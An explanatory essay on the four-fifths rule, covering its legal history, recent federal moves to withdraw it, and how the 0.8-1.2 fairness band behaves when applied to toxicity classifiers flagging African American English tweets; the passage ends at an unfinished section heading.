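The agencies also normally look at an employer's whole selection process first. They examine a single component only in certain circumstances, for example when courts have already held that a requirement such as a minimum height is not job related. The equivalent for a platform would be to compare what happens to each group's posts after human review and appeals, which can differ from what the classifier alone would have done.

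Employers have good reason to care about the threshold, because the agencies require them to justify a procedure only if it has adverse impact. The agencies consider such a procedure discriminatory unless the employer validates it, which means producing evidence, to professional standards, that it measures what the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of validation study, which checks whether test scores predict job performance. Raghavan and Kim, who are far more sympathetic to the doctrine, agree that validation is complex and expensive and that employers therefore had strong incentives to stay above four-fifths.

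The four agencies never presented the number as a definition of discrimination. In a set of questions and answers that followed the Guidelines, they called it a rule of thumb, a practical way to keep their attention on "serious discrepancies". They also disclaimed its use for resolving individual complaints. Section 1607.4(D) itself contains exceptions, which Raghavan and Kim summarise:

- A ratio above four-fifths can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms.
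- A ratio below four-fifths may not count if it comes from a small number of applicants.
- Special recruitment can distort the ratio by attracting more applicants from a disadvantaged group.
- Discrimination can distort it by discouraging people from applying.

The following example illustrates the recruitment exception. Suppose an employer hires 30% of its white applicants and 30 of its 100 Black applicants. The next year it advertises widely in Black neighbourhoods, attracts 100 additional Black applicants and hires 10 of them. It now hires 40 of 200 Black applicants, or 20%. If it still hires 30% of its white applicants, its ratio has dropped from 1.0 to 0.67, although it hired more Black people than before.

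Discouragement has the opposite effect. If only the most confident women apply to a company with a bad reputation, their selection rate may look fine. Flag rates could mislead in the same way, because people who are tired of having their posts flagged may leave the platform or change how they write.

### Why courts prefer significance tests

Courts have generally declined to use the four-fifths rule as the test for a prima facie case. In a footnote to *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a plurality of the Supreme Court noted the technical criticism of the rule and wrote that it "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". One federal appeals court said in 1985 that the rule was not legally binding, and another wrote in 2010 that it had not been particularly persuasive.

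*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) concerned a drug test that nearly all of the city's police officers passed, so the ratio of pass rates was bound to be close to one, like the retention ratio in the layoff case in the previous section. The appeals court said that the four-fifths rule could be a helpful benchmark in some circumstances, but that courts should not treat it as generally decisive. Watkins and Chen mention a more recent federal ruling that satisfying the rule did not protect a defendant when other tests showed a statistically significant gap.

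Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a plaintiff to win. Some plaintiffs with ratios below the threshold have established a prima facie case, while others have failed to because their samples were small. Employers with ratios above the threshold have still had to defend their practices.

The rule's main problem is that it ignores chance. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. Firm 1 has 100 applicants of each sex and Firm 2 has 10. Both have a ratio of 0.67 and fail the four-fifths rule, but the gap at Firm 1 is less likely to be due to chance. If Firm 2 had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men.

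The table below adds an invented third firm and gives each firm's result from Fisher's exact test, one of the tests that courts use. The result is the probability that the gap between men and women would be at least as large as the actual one if the firm had drawn the same number of hires at random from all its applicants.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Chance of a gap at least this large |
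|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 14% |
| Firm 2 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Firm 3 | 500 of 1,000 | 430 of 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.2% |

The figure for Firm 2 is 100% because even the most equal split of its five hires between the two sexes, three to two, fails the four-fifths rule.

Firm 1 is a less clear case than it looks, because chance would produce its gap 14% of the time. Courts conventionally call a difference significant only if that figure is below 10%, 5% or 1%. With 200 applicants of each sex and the same hiring rates, it would be about 3%. Firm 3 easily passes the four-fifths rule, although chance would almost never produce its gap.

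Watkins and Chen add that the shift happened partly because few people could run a significance test in 1978, whereas any laptop can today. The EEOC also moved in this direction. According to Raghavan and Kim, it repeated in its 2023 guidance on hiring software that the four-fifths rule is not always appropriate and does not replace a significance test.

With enough applicants, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so some courts also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice. They sometimes use the four-fifths ratio for this, though they often use other measures. This is probably the ratio's best use, because it measures the size of a disparity, while a significance test measures how easily chance could explain it. Anyone who computes a disparate impact ratio on a few hundred tweets also needs a significance test.

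Regulators in other fields have mostly avoided the four-fifths threshold. Watkins and Chen report that the main fair lending regulations don't mention it in connection with disparate impact. The Justice Department warns in its manual on discrimination by recipients of federal money that the rule does not suit every kind of disparity, even in employment. The Labor Department office that succeeded the one behind the 1974 memo has dropped the rule from its compliance manual.

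### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration set out to end the federal government's use of disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI, the section of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money.

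The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on 9 June 2026. The office argues that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White candidates had outperformed the others on a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, and the city threw out the results rather than risk a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. The office concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they penalise unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent.

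The office would keep the three steps but make each harder for plaintiffs. At the first step, plaintiffs would need detailed proof that the specific practice caused the gap. At the second, employers would only have to show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, so the warehouse in the earlier example could win by pointing out that its jobs involve lifting. At the third, plaintiffs would have to prove that an alternative would work equally well at no greater cost.

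Part of the office's argument about incentives is sound. Employers do try to stay above the threshold, and hiring by race is one way to do it. But an employer can also stay above it by dropping a test that has nothing to do with the job, which is what the doctrine is meant to encourage. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine on this ground in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows argues that the question under Title VII is the same for any screening device: whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows thinks this question matters more now that software can reject qualified applicants for reasons even the employer can't explain.

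The office objects to what the agencies demand once they find adverse impact, above all the validation studies. It does not discuss the four-fifths rule, but the rule is part of the Guidelines, so withdrawing them would remove it too.

Several agencies acted over the following months:

- OPM, the federal government's personnel office and successor to the Civil Service Commission, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The change took effect on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.
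- The Federal Trade Commission gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact in August. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* gives its reasons, which were that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.
- The Labor Department deleted its own copy of the Guidelines with effect from 26 October, as part of the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026). The department noted that this did not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines or their existence more broadly.

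The EEOC's copy of the Guidelines, which contains section 1607.4(D), matters most. In June the Office of Legal Counsel described the Guidelines as "still in effect today" but called them unconstitutional. By October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. On that schedule, the four-fifths rule is still in force in early December 2026 but would end within weeks.

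The EEOC has a second, slower proposal to end the requirement that employers keep records of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. This could matter more than the loss of the threshold, because employers can't calculate each group's selection rate without those records.

### What an agency can withdraw

Agencies can rescind their own guidelines and decide which cases to bring, but they can't repeal Title VII, which contains both the requirement to justify a practice that causes a disparate impact and the employer's defence. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not change the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. Ogletree Deakins stresses that workers and state agencies can still sue.

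The four-fifths rule is more vulnerable than the disparate impact doctrine. The statute sets no numerical threshold, so the rule has always depended on regulations and on judges' willingness to consult it. Once the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, plaintiffs will still have to show a disparity at the first step, and will probably use the same significance tests as before. Employers may lose more than plaintiffs. SIOP (2025), the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, warns that employers would lose a valuable resource for choosing selection tools. They would also lose an official method for proving that a test is job related, while remaining liable if it is not.

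A larger change would have to come from Congress or the Supreme Court. In *Ricci*, Justice Scalia predicted that the Court would one day have to decide whether the disparate impact provisions violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a question the majority left open. Some states and cities are moving in the opposite direction from Washington. Ogletree Deakins reports that a growing number of them require bias audits of automated hiring tools and enforce their own disparate impact standards.

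## How the rule became an acceptance band of 0.8 to 1.2

The four-fifths threshold will remain in use even if the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, because computer scientists have used it for more than a decade to judge algorithms unrelated to hiring. Researchers turned it into a formula, and software developers built the formula into free toolkits that anyone can run on a classifier. The threshold also gained an upper limit, which the employment rule never had.

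### A rule of thumb becomes a definition

Watkins and Chen trace the formula to *Certifying and removing disparate impact* by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014). Under its definition, a dataset has disparate impact if

P(good outcome | minority group) / P(good outcome | majority group) ≤ 0.8

Feldman and colleagues credited Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, computer scientists who had studied the 80% rule before them. They called their own definition of disparate impact a generalisation of the EEOC's rule, and noted that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that disparate impact is not illegal in itself. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the definition considers only the data at hand and ignores statistical significance. But the definition itself includes none of these caveats. Under it, a dataset "has disparate impact" whenever the ratio is low enough,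 and other researchers could copy it without the surrounding text.

Watkins and Chen also write that Feldman and colleagues limited the four-fifths value to "notational convenience only", but in the paper that phrase refers to coding the minority group as 0 and the majority group as 1. Feldman and colleagues use 0.8 as a real threshold.

The new definition also differs slightly from the Guidelines, under which a ratio of exactly 0.8 passes. Under the new definition, it fails. A second version of the definition, later in the same paper, lets it pass. This version divides the majority's rate by the minority's and finds disparate impact if the result is above 1.25. That threshold is the same lower limit with the ratio inverted, not an upper limit on the original ratio.

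Feldman and colleagues wanted to use the threshold to check companies that will not disclose their algorithms. An auditor tries to predict each person's group from the rest of the company's data. If these predictions aren't accurate enough, no algorithm that uses the same data could have treated the groups very differently.

Their measure of the auditor's success is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on the two groups, which is 50% for random guessing. Suppose an algorithm selects 40% of the minority. If the ratio is 0.8, it selects 50% of the majority. An auditor who guesses that everyone selected belongs to the majority, and everyone else to the minority, misclassifies 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, for a balanced error rate of 45%. So if no method of predicting group membership gets the error down to 45%, the ratio must be above 0.8.

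This check can't rule out disparate impact when a toxicity classifier is compared on AAE and SAE tweets. Researchers assign the dialect with a model that reads only the text, so an auditor with the same model would predict every tweet's dialect correctly. The check would then show only that some classifier could treat the dialects very differently, which is already known. To find out whether a particular classifier does, researchers have to compute the ratio on its actual predictions.

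### What the toolkits recommend

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced a free IBM toolkit with more than 71 measures of bias, including the disparate impact ratio, which has an ideal value of 1. Bellamy and colleagues stress that there is "no one best metric relevant for all contexts". But people who tried early versions of their demonstration website were overwhelmed by the choices, so the team simplified it. They also learned from users that it was important to show a colour-coded range of values considered fair or biased.

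Much of the band's appeal is probably that a newcomer can easily understand a green bar, while a ratio of 0.86 means little to them.

According to Watkins and Chen, the website shows the four-fifths threshold, and a tutorial on medical spending data describes predictions as fair if

1 − min(DI, 1/DI) < 0.2

where DI is the disparate impact ratio. This accepts any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25.

Aequitas, an auditing toolkit for data scientists and policymakers, reaches the same band by a different formula. Aequitas' *Understanding Output* lets the user choose a tolerance τ and counts a group as treated fairly if

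1 − τ ≤ ratio ≤ 1 / (1 − τ)

Setting τ to 20% gives a band of 0.8 to 1.25, which the page describes as in line with the 80% rule. Aequitas also applies the band to other measures, including error rates, which the employment rule has never covered. In its example, the false positive rate is 95% for Black people and 90% for white people, a ratio of 1.06, which is inside the band.

Holistic AI's *Metrics*, a documentation page for another toolkit, gives a "fair area" of 0.8 to 1.2 for disparate impact. It lists the four-fifths rule separately, with the same description ("ratio of success rates") and range, and gives no reason for either limit.

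Fairlearn's developers recommend no threshold. They provide a function for the ratio and mention that it could implement the four-fifths rule, but under the heading "Often Misapplied" they warn that the rule has no validity outside American federal employment law and that passing it can give a false sense of legal safety. The warning does not always stop people from using the rule. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360.

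IBM's commercial documentation also gives no acceptance band. *Disparate impact in Watson OpenScale fairness metrics* (2023) only explains how to calculate the ratio. By 2025 IBM offered the measure for text classification with generative AI, according to *Disparate impact evaluation metric* (2025). That would cover a toxicity classifier that works by prompting a language model to label posts as abusive or not.

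Watkins and Chen surveyed seven fairness tools in February 2022 and found that all except Fairlearn suggested an 80% threshold. The four with public download counts together had more than 600,000 downloads. One of the four, Audit-AI, described a ratio above 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which it has never been. Another product graded mortgage lending with cutoffs at 80% and 90%. Watkins and Chen admit that it is hard to establish how much of this the 2014 paper caused.

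### Why there is an upper limit, and why it should be 1.25

The employment rule needs no upper limit because its denominator is always the highest group's rate, so the ratio can't exceed one. When researchers fix the reference group in advance, the ratio can exceed one, and a lower limit alone catches disparities in only one direction.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which evaluates fairness methods in eight domains, also states that with a fixed pair of groups, a ratio far from one in either direction is a disparity.

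A classifier that flags AAE tweets three times as often as SAE tweets has an unfavourable-outcome ratio of 3.0, so it passes a test whose only limit is a minimum of 0.8. Such a test passes every classifier that flags AAE more often than SAE and fails only those that flag AAE much less often.

The natural upper limit is 1.25, the reciprocal of 0.8, because whether a classifier passes then doesn't depend on which group is in the denominator. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) uses the 0.8 to 1.25 band, as do Aequitas and the AI Fairness 360 tutorial.

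With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the verdict can depend on which group's rate is divided by the other's. A classifier that copied the Davidson annotators would have an unfavourable ratio of 1.225 (98% for AAE divided by 80% for SAE), which is unfair according to Holistic AI's range and fair according to Aequitas's. Dividing SAE by AAE instead gives 0.816, which passes under both.

The favourable ratio divides the rate at which the classifier lets AAE tweets through by the rate for SAE tweets, so its lower limit caps how much better SAE tweets can do. A band of 0.8 to 1.2 allows the classifier to let SAE tweets through up to 25% more often than AAE tweets, but AAE tweets only up to 20% more often than SAE tweets. The band is therefore slightly stricter about a disadvantage to SAE authors, which is presumably not what people intend when they use it to protect AAE authors.

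Halevy and colleagues give 0.8 to 1.2 as the acceptable range "in practice" and cite Biddle's 2006 handbook on employment tests, the source of the story about the committee that compromised between 70% and 90%. The handbook passage that Watkins and Chen quote is about the 80% threshold and mentions no upper limit. An upper limit would serve no purpose in the employment rule.

Someone most likely got 1.2 by adding the distance between 0.8 and 1 to the other side of 1. This is an inference, but Holistic AI's table supports it. Most of the table's ranges are symmetric around the ideal value, such as −0.1 to 0.1 for differences between success rates, where the ideal is 0. The same method gives 0.8 to 1.2 for ratios, where the ideal is 1. The one exception among the ratios, a comparison of average scores, has a range of 0.8 to 1.25, so whoever compiled the table evidently knew of both conventions.

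If the reference group never changes, a range of 0.8 to 1.2 allows the same gap in percentage points in both directions. When the classifier flags 20% of SAE tweets, for example, it may flag between 16% and 24% of AAE tweets. A researcher who has a good reason to fix the reference group and cares about percentage points could therefore defend an upper limit of 1.2, though it would be better to state the allowed gap directly.

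The misprint in Watkins and Chen's upper limit may come from a difference in notation. They print the same expression as Aequitas, 1/(1 − τ), but τ is 0.2 in Aequitas's formula and 0.8 in theirs.

### What the band lets through

The choice between 1.2 and 1.25 matters much less than the choice between the two ratios. Let p again be the flag rate for AAE tweets and q the flag rate for SAE tweets. The favourable ratio is at least 0.8 when

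1 − p ≥ 0.8 × (1 − q), which is the same as p ≤ 0.2 + 0.8q

The unfavourable ratio is at most 1.2 when

p ≤ 1.2q

Suppose a platform's classifier flags 2% of SAE posts. Under the favourable ratio, it can flag up to 21.6% of AAE posts, 10.8 times the SAE rate, and still pass. Under the unfavourable ratio, it can flag at most 2.4%.

The two upper limits on p are equal when 0.2 + 0.8q = 1.2q, which gives q = 50%. The favourable ratio is the more lenient test below that value, and the unfavourable ratio is more lenient above it. The table shows which AAE flag rates pass at four SAE flag rates. Its last column applies another common convention, which accepts a difference of up to 10 percentage points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses that convention and describes it as a research convention, not a binding legal standard.

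| SAE flag rate | AAE flag rates with DI_fav from 0.8 to 1.2 | AAE flag rates with DI_unfav from 0.8 to 1.2 | AAE flag rates within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% to 21.6% | 1.6% to 2.4% | 0% to 12% |
| 20% | 4% to 36% | 16% to 24% | 10% to 30% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 80% | 76% to 84% | 64% to 96% | 70% to 90% |

All three tests agree if the classifier flags half of the SAE tweets, which is perhaps why the conventions look interchangeable to people who work on balanced data. Real platforms flag a few posts in a hundred, and at those rates the tests disagree widely. In the first row, raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.25 would change the highest acceptable AAE flag rate from 2.4% to 2.5%, while switching to the favourable ratio would change it to 21.6%.

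The employment rule compares the rates at which people get something good, such as a job, so a researcher who follows it faithfully will compute the favourable ratio. That version is far too lenient on ordinary platform traffic.

The unfavourable ratio has the opposite problem when flags are rare, because its band is so narrow that chance can push a fair classifier outside it. Suppose a classifier has a 2% chance of flagging a post in either dialect, and a researcher tests it on 1,000 posts from each group. It will flag about 20 posts in each group, give or take four or five. If it flags 20 SAE posts, it passes only if it flags between 16 and 24 AAE posts. Because both counts vary, the ratio will fall outside 0.8 to 1.2 about half the time. With 100,000 posts from each group, this would almost never happen. Using the unfavourable ratio on realistic traffic therefore requires a very large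 sample.

The sample's content matters as well as its size. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model passes or fails this kind of test only on a particular dataset. The same hiring model might pass on applicants from New York and fail on applicants from Atlanta. They also warn that a firm can improve its result by adding well-qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group to the test data.

This would be easy to do with posts. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 1,000 AAE posts and 20 of 1,000 SAE posts, so its unfavourable ratio is 3.0. If the platform adds 2,000 AAE posts about the weather to the test data, and the classifier flags none of them, the AAE flag rate falls to 2% and the ratio to 1.0, even though the unchanged classifier still flags the same 60 AAE posts.

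### The objection to borrowing the term

Watkins and Chen object to the whole translation from law to software, and not only to the numbers. They call it "epistemic trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. Their argument reconstructs how the text of the Guidelines could have turned into the formula, one change at a time:

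1. The Guidelines state that federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.
2. Someone replaces "will generally be regarded as evidence of" with "defines". This removes the agencies, the exceptions and the rest of the legal case, including the employer's defence.
3. "Selection rate" becomes "positive outcome rate", so the rule covers any decision with a good and a bad result. Watkins and Chen accept this change, provided that the outcome is still something people want.
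4. "Race, sex, or ethnic group" becomes any attribute with two values. This forces several groups into two, such as white and non-white.
5. "The group with the highest rate" becomes "the majority group".
6. A researcher applies the result to a dataset, whose rows become the comparison population.

Applying the formula to toxicity classifiers adds at least two more changes. The third change relies on the "positive" prediction in the code being the good outcome, but a flag is a penalty. The unit also changes, because a selection rate counts job applicants while a flag rate counts posts, and one person may write hundreds of them. A few prolific authors whose posts are often flagged could produce a low favourable ratio even if the classifier treated everyone else in the group much like the reference group.

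Watkins and Chen think the borrowed name does practical harm. A company that runs a toolkit and gets a ratio of 0.85 may believe it has complied with the law, or find it convenient to say so. It can then skip the expensive work of finding out what causes the gap and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. They also report that the threshold has spread to countries where American employment law does not apply. They therefore ask researchers to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact".

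Some researchers have not followed the advice. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States, although courts generally prefer significance tests. It correctly describes the rule as a comparison with the highest group's rate, but within a few lines its formula divides by the rate of a fixed "privileged" group instead, which is the fifth change in Watkins and Chen's list.

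The best reply to Watkins and Chen is that a number can be useful for screening without legal force. The four-fifths rule began as a quick way to decide which employers to investigate, and a platform could use a ratio in the same way to decide which classifiers to examine. Raghavan and Kim, who agree that the rule is not a legal test, argue for comparing outcomes this way. Such comparisons need no labels, so biased labels can't distort them. If a firm trains a model on its own past discriminatory hiring decisions, the model may look accurate for every group because the labels contain the same discrimination. A comparison of selection rates would still show the gap, and the firm would have to explain it. The firm might also look for a different model, since models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their disparities.

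This reply is a convincing defence of the ratio, and it also applies to toxicity classifiers, whose labels come from annotators who may be biased against AAE. It does not justify the name, or any claim that a ratio above 0.8 shows compliance with the law. It also assumes that the screening test picks out the right cases, which the usual band often fails to do. A platform that screened its classifiers with the favourable ratio would not investigate one that flagged 2% of SAE posts and 20% of AAE posts.

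## What the two ratios showed on classifiers of tweets

Halevy and colleagues computed both ratios on the same classifiers, and their results show how much the verdict depends on the choice of ratio. On one dataset, a classifier passed on the unfavourable ratio but failed badly on the favourable one. On another dataset, a different classifier did the opposite. Newer models have replaced the ones in this 2021 paper, but the arithmetic behind its results applies to any classifier.

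### The tweets and the classifiers

Halevy and colleagues used the Davidson and Founta collections of tweets, a third that Jennifer Golbeck's team labeled for harassment, and a fourth that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy labeled for racism and sexism. One person had written 99% of the racist tweets in the fourth collection, and two others had written 70% of the sexist ones. Because of this flaw, Halevy and colleagues took only its racist and sexist tweets and used them only in combination with other data.

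They trained classifiers on the Davidson and Founta collections separately, and on two merged datasets. The "Toxic" aggregate combines all four collections and counts any abusive, offensive, hateful or harassing tweet as toxic. The "Hate" aggregate contains 123,886 tweets and uses a narrower label covering only hate speech, racism and sexism.

AAE tweets are scarce in all the datasets. The Davidson collection has 4,878 tweets with an estimated AAE probability of at least 0.6, the Founta collection has 1,265, Golbeck's has 92, and the Waseem and Hovy subset has 12. The SAE group appears to include every other tweet, since the AAE and SAE counts for the merged datasets in the paper's appendix add up to the entire test set. A tweet with an AAE probability of 0.59, or one in no identifiable dialect, would therefore count as SAE.

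The researchers compared eight classifiers:

- Three were logistic regressions, a simple statistical model. One counted single words and word pairs (n-grams), one weighted words by how distinctive they are (TF-IDF), and one used GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning.
- One was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fine-tuned to detect toxicity.
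- Three were versions of BERT with a training method meant to reduce bias. Two of these, called OC and SOC, discourage the model from relying too heavily on particular words. The third was MinDiff, which penalises differences between the scores of two groups.
- The last was the researchers' own ensemble. BERT screens every tweet, and if it flags one that the dialect model considers AAE, a second classifier decides. That second classifier had first learned from unlabeled tweets associated with African American authors, and then from the AAE tweets in the labeled data.

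They trained on 80% of each dataset, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 10%. They repeated this with ten random seeds, which change the starting point of training, and reported the averages.

### Results on four datasets

The table shows both ratios for selected classifiers. The annotator rows treat the human labels as a classifier's predictions. The flag rates in the other rows are approximate because they were calculated from the two averaged ratios.

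| Dataset | Predictions from | AAE flag rate | SAE flag rate | DI_unfav | DI_fav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Annotators | 98% | 80% | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Davidson | N-gram | 98% | 81% | 1.203 | 0.112 |
| Davidson | TF-IDF | 99% | 89% | 1.111 | 0.100 |
| Davidson | BERT | 98% | 80% | 1.231 | 0.098 |
| Davidson | Ensemble | 98% | 80% | 1.223 | 0.114 |
| Founta | Annotators | 84% | 26% | 3.23 | 0.22 |
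| Founta | N-gram | 85% | 25% | 3.398 | 0.194 |
| Founta | BERT with SOC | 88% | 26% | 3.315 | 0.166 |
| Founta | Ensemble | 87% | 27% | 3.243 | 0.180 |
| Toxic aggregate | Annotators | 94% | 36% | 2.61 | 0.09 |
| Toxic aggregate | N-gram | 96% | 33% | 2.904 | 0.059 |
| Toxic aggregate | TF-IDF | 90% | 29% | 3.121 | 0.136 |
| Toxic aggregate | BERT | 96% | 34% | 2.850 | 0.058 |
| Toxic aggregate | Ensemble | 95% | 34% | 2.778 | 0.072 |
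| Hate aggregate | Annotators | 8% | 7% | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Hate aggregate | N-gram | 4% | 3% | 1.316 | 0.990 |
| Hate aggregate | TF-IDF | 3% | 1% | 2.156 | 0.985 |
| Hate aggregate | BERT | 7% | 5% | 1.231 | 0.987 |
| Hate aggregate | Ensemble | 2% | 5% | 0.445 | 1.030 |

On the Davidson tweets, the TF-IDF classifier has an unfavourable ratio of 1.111, which is inside the band of 0.8 to 1.2, but a favourable ratio of 0.100, which is far below it. On the Hate aggregate, the n-gram classifier has a favourable ratio of 0.990, which is inside the band, but an unfavourable ratio of 1.316, which is above it.

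The flag rates explain the reversal. The TF-IDF classifier flagged about 99% of AAE tweets and 89% of SAE tweets. With an SAE flag rate of 89%, the unfavourable ratio can't exceed 1/0.89, or 1.12, and this classifier is close to that maximum. But it let through about 1% of AAE tweets and 11% of SAE tweets, and the favourable ratio reflects that tenfold difference. On the Hate aggregate, the n-gram classifier flagged about 4% of AAE tweets and 3% of SAE tweets. Nearly all tweets from both groups got through, so the favourable ratio is close to one. The difference in flag rates is small, but it is large relative to the rates themselves, so the unfavourable ratio is further from one.

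The band also favoured less accurate classifiers. All eight classifiers on the Davidson tweets had unfavourable ratios between 1.108 and 1.248, so they all pass with an upper limit of 1.25. Only TF-IDF, GloVe and MinDiff pass with an upper limit of 1.2, and they were the three least accurate, with accuracies of 87% to 89% compared with about 95% or more for the others. The TF-IDF classifier passed because it wrongly flagged 60% of non-toxic SAE tweets, which brought the SAE flag rate closer to the AAE rate. It also wrongly flagged 85% of non-toxic AAE tweets.

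Similarly, on the Hate aggregate, only the GloVe classifier had an unfavourable ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, at 0.947, and it missed 96% of the hateful AAE tweets and 88% of the hateful SAE tweets. Halevy and colleagues describe the predictions on this dataset as fairer than on the others, though they attribute this to the classifiers' poor performance. The favourable ratios do look fair, but the unfavourable ratios are no better than on the Davidson tweets, and the TF-IDF classifier flagged AAE tweets more than twice as often as SAE tweets.

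### How closely the classifiers copied their labels

A classifier that agreed with the annotators on every tweet would have the same ratios as the labels. Most of the classifiers had ratios close to the labels'. On the Davidson tweets, BERT's ratios of 1.231 and 0.098 almost match the labels' 1.23 and 0.10. BERT classified about 10 of the AAE tweets in the test set as non-toxic, while annotators had marked about 13 as non-toxic.

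The label ratios are imprecise because the paper reports the shares as whole percentages. For the Hate aggregate, the reported 8% and 7% could be as close as 7.5% and 7.5% or as far apart as 8.5% and 6.5% before rounding, so the unfavourable ratio in the labels could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3. BERT's ratio on that dataset is 1.231, so BERT may have reproduced the gap in the labels or widened it.

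The evidence that the classifiers widened the gap is clearer on the Toxic aggregate. Annotators marked 94% of AAE tweets and 36% of SAE tweets as toxic, while BERT flagged about 96% and 34%. BERT missed 16% of the toxic SAE tweets but fewer than 1% of the toxic AAE tweets, and it wrongly flagged 30% of the non-toxic AAE tweets but only 5% of the non-toxic SAE tweets. When its prediction was uncertain, BERT apparently tended to label AAE tweets toxic and SAE tweets non-toxic, as one would expect from a model that has learned that nearly all AAE tweets in its training data are toxic.

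The gap in the labels may come partly from annotators misjudging AAE, which a later section discusses. The way researchers collected the tweets also matters, and it has a large effect on the Toxic aggregate. Nearly four-fifths of that dataset's AAE tweets come from the Davidson collection, which contains only tweets with a term from a hate speech list. About two-thirds of its SAE tweets come from the Founta collection, most of which is a random sample of Twitter. The comparison is therefore largely between AAE tweets found by searching for hate speech terms and SAE tweets sampled at random.

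A hypothetical classifier that ignores dialect shows roughly how large this effect is. Within each collection, it would flag AAE and SAE tweets at the same rate, the rate at which annotators marked that collection's SAE tweets as toxic (80% for Davidson, 26% for Founta, and so on). Across the merged dataset, it would flag about 68% of AAE tweets and 36% of SAE tweets. Its unfavourable ratio would be 1.9 and its favourable ratio 0.50, so it would fail both tests by a wide margin without treating tweets differently because of dialect.

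Merging also makes changes in the ratios hard to interpret. Halevy and colleagues saw the unfavourable ratio fall between the Founta collection and the Toxic aggregate, and initially took this as partial evidence that a larger dataset reduces bias. For BERT with SOC, it fell from 3.315 to 2.837. But that classifier became harsher on AAE tweets, flagging about 88% of them on the Founta collection and 96% on the aggregate. The ratio fell because the SAE flag rate rose proportionally more, from 26% to 34%. The favourable ratio also fell, from 0.166 to 0.059, which indicates more bias. The researchers conclude in their discussion that a larger dataset is not enough.

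### What the ensemble changed

The ensemble's second classifier receives only AAE tweets that BERT has already flagged. It can remove those flags but cannot add any, and it does not affect SAE tweets. Compared with the BERT model inside it, the ensemble can therefore only lower the unfavourable ratio and raise the favourable one.

The ratios Halevy and colleagues report changed little on three of the four datasets, although they write that the ensemble substantially reduces racial bias. On the Toxic aggregate, the favourable ratio rose from 0.058 with BERT to 0.072 with the ensemble. Of the roughly 620 AAE tweets in the test set, BERT let through about 24 and the ensemble about 29. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the ensemble would have had to let through about 326.

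One probable reason is that the second classifier learned from the same toxicity labels as the first, and 94% of the AAE tweets in the Toxic aggregate were labeled toxic. Familiarity with the dialect can't help a classifier much if almost all of its training examples in that dialect are labeled toxic.

On the Hate aggregate, where toxic labels were rare, the ensemble overshot parity, flagging about 2% of AAE tweets and 5% of SAE tweets, an unfavourable ratio of 0.445. It missed 80% of the hateful AAE tweets, compared with 52% for BERT. Its favourable ratio was 1.030, so close to 1 that it barely shows the disparity.

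The ensemble's improvement is probably also smaller outside the test, because the same dialect model selects tweets for the second classifier and determines which tweets count as AAE when the researchers compute the ratios. If the dialect model misclassifies an AAE tweet as SAE, the tweet's author doesn't benefit from the second classifier, and the tweet isn't counted in the AAE flag rate.

### The MinDiff runs that collapsed

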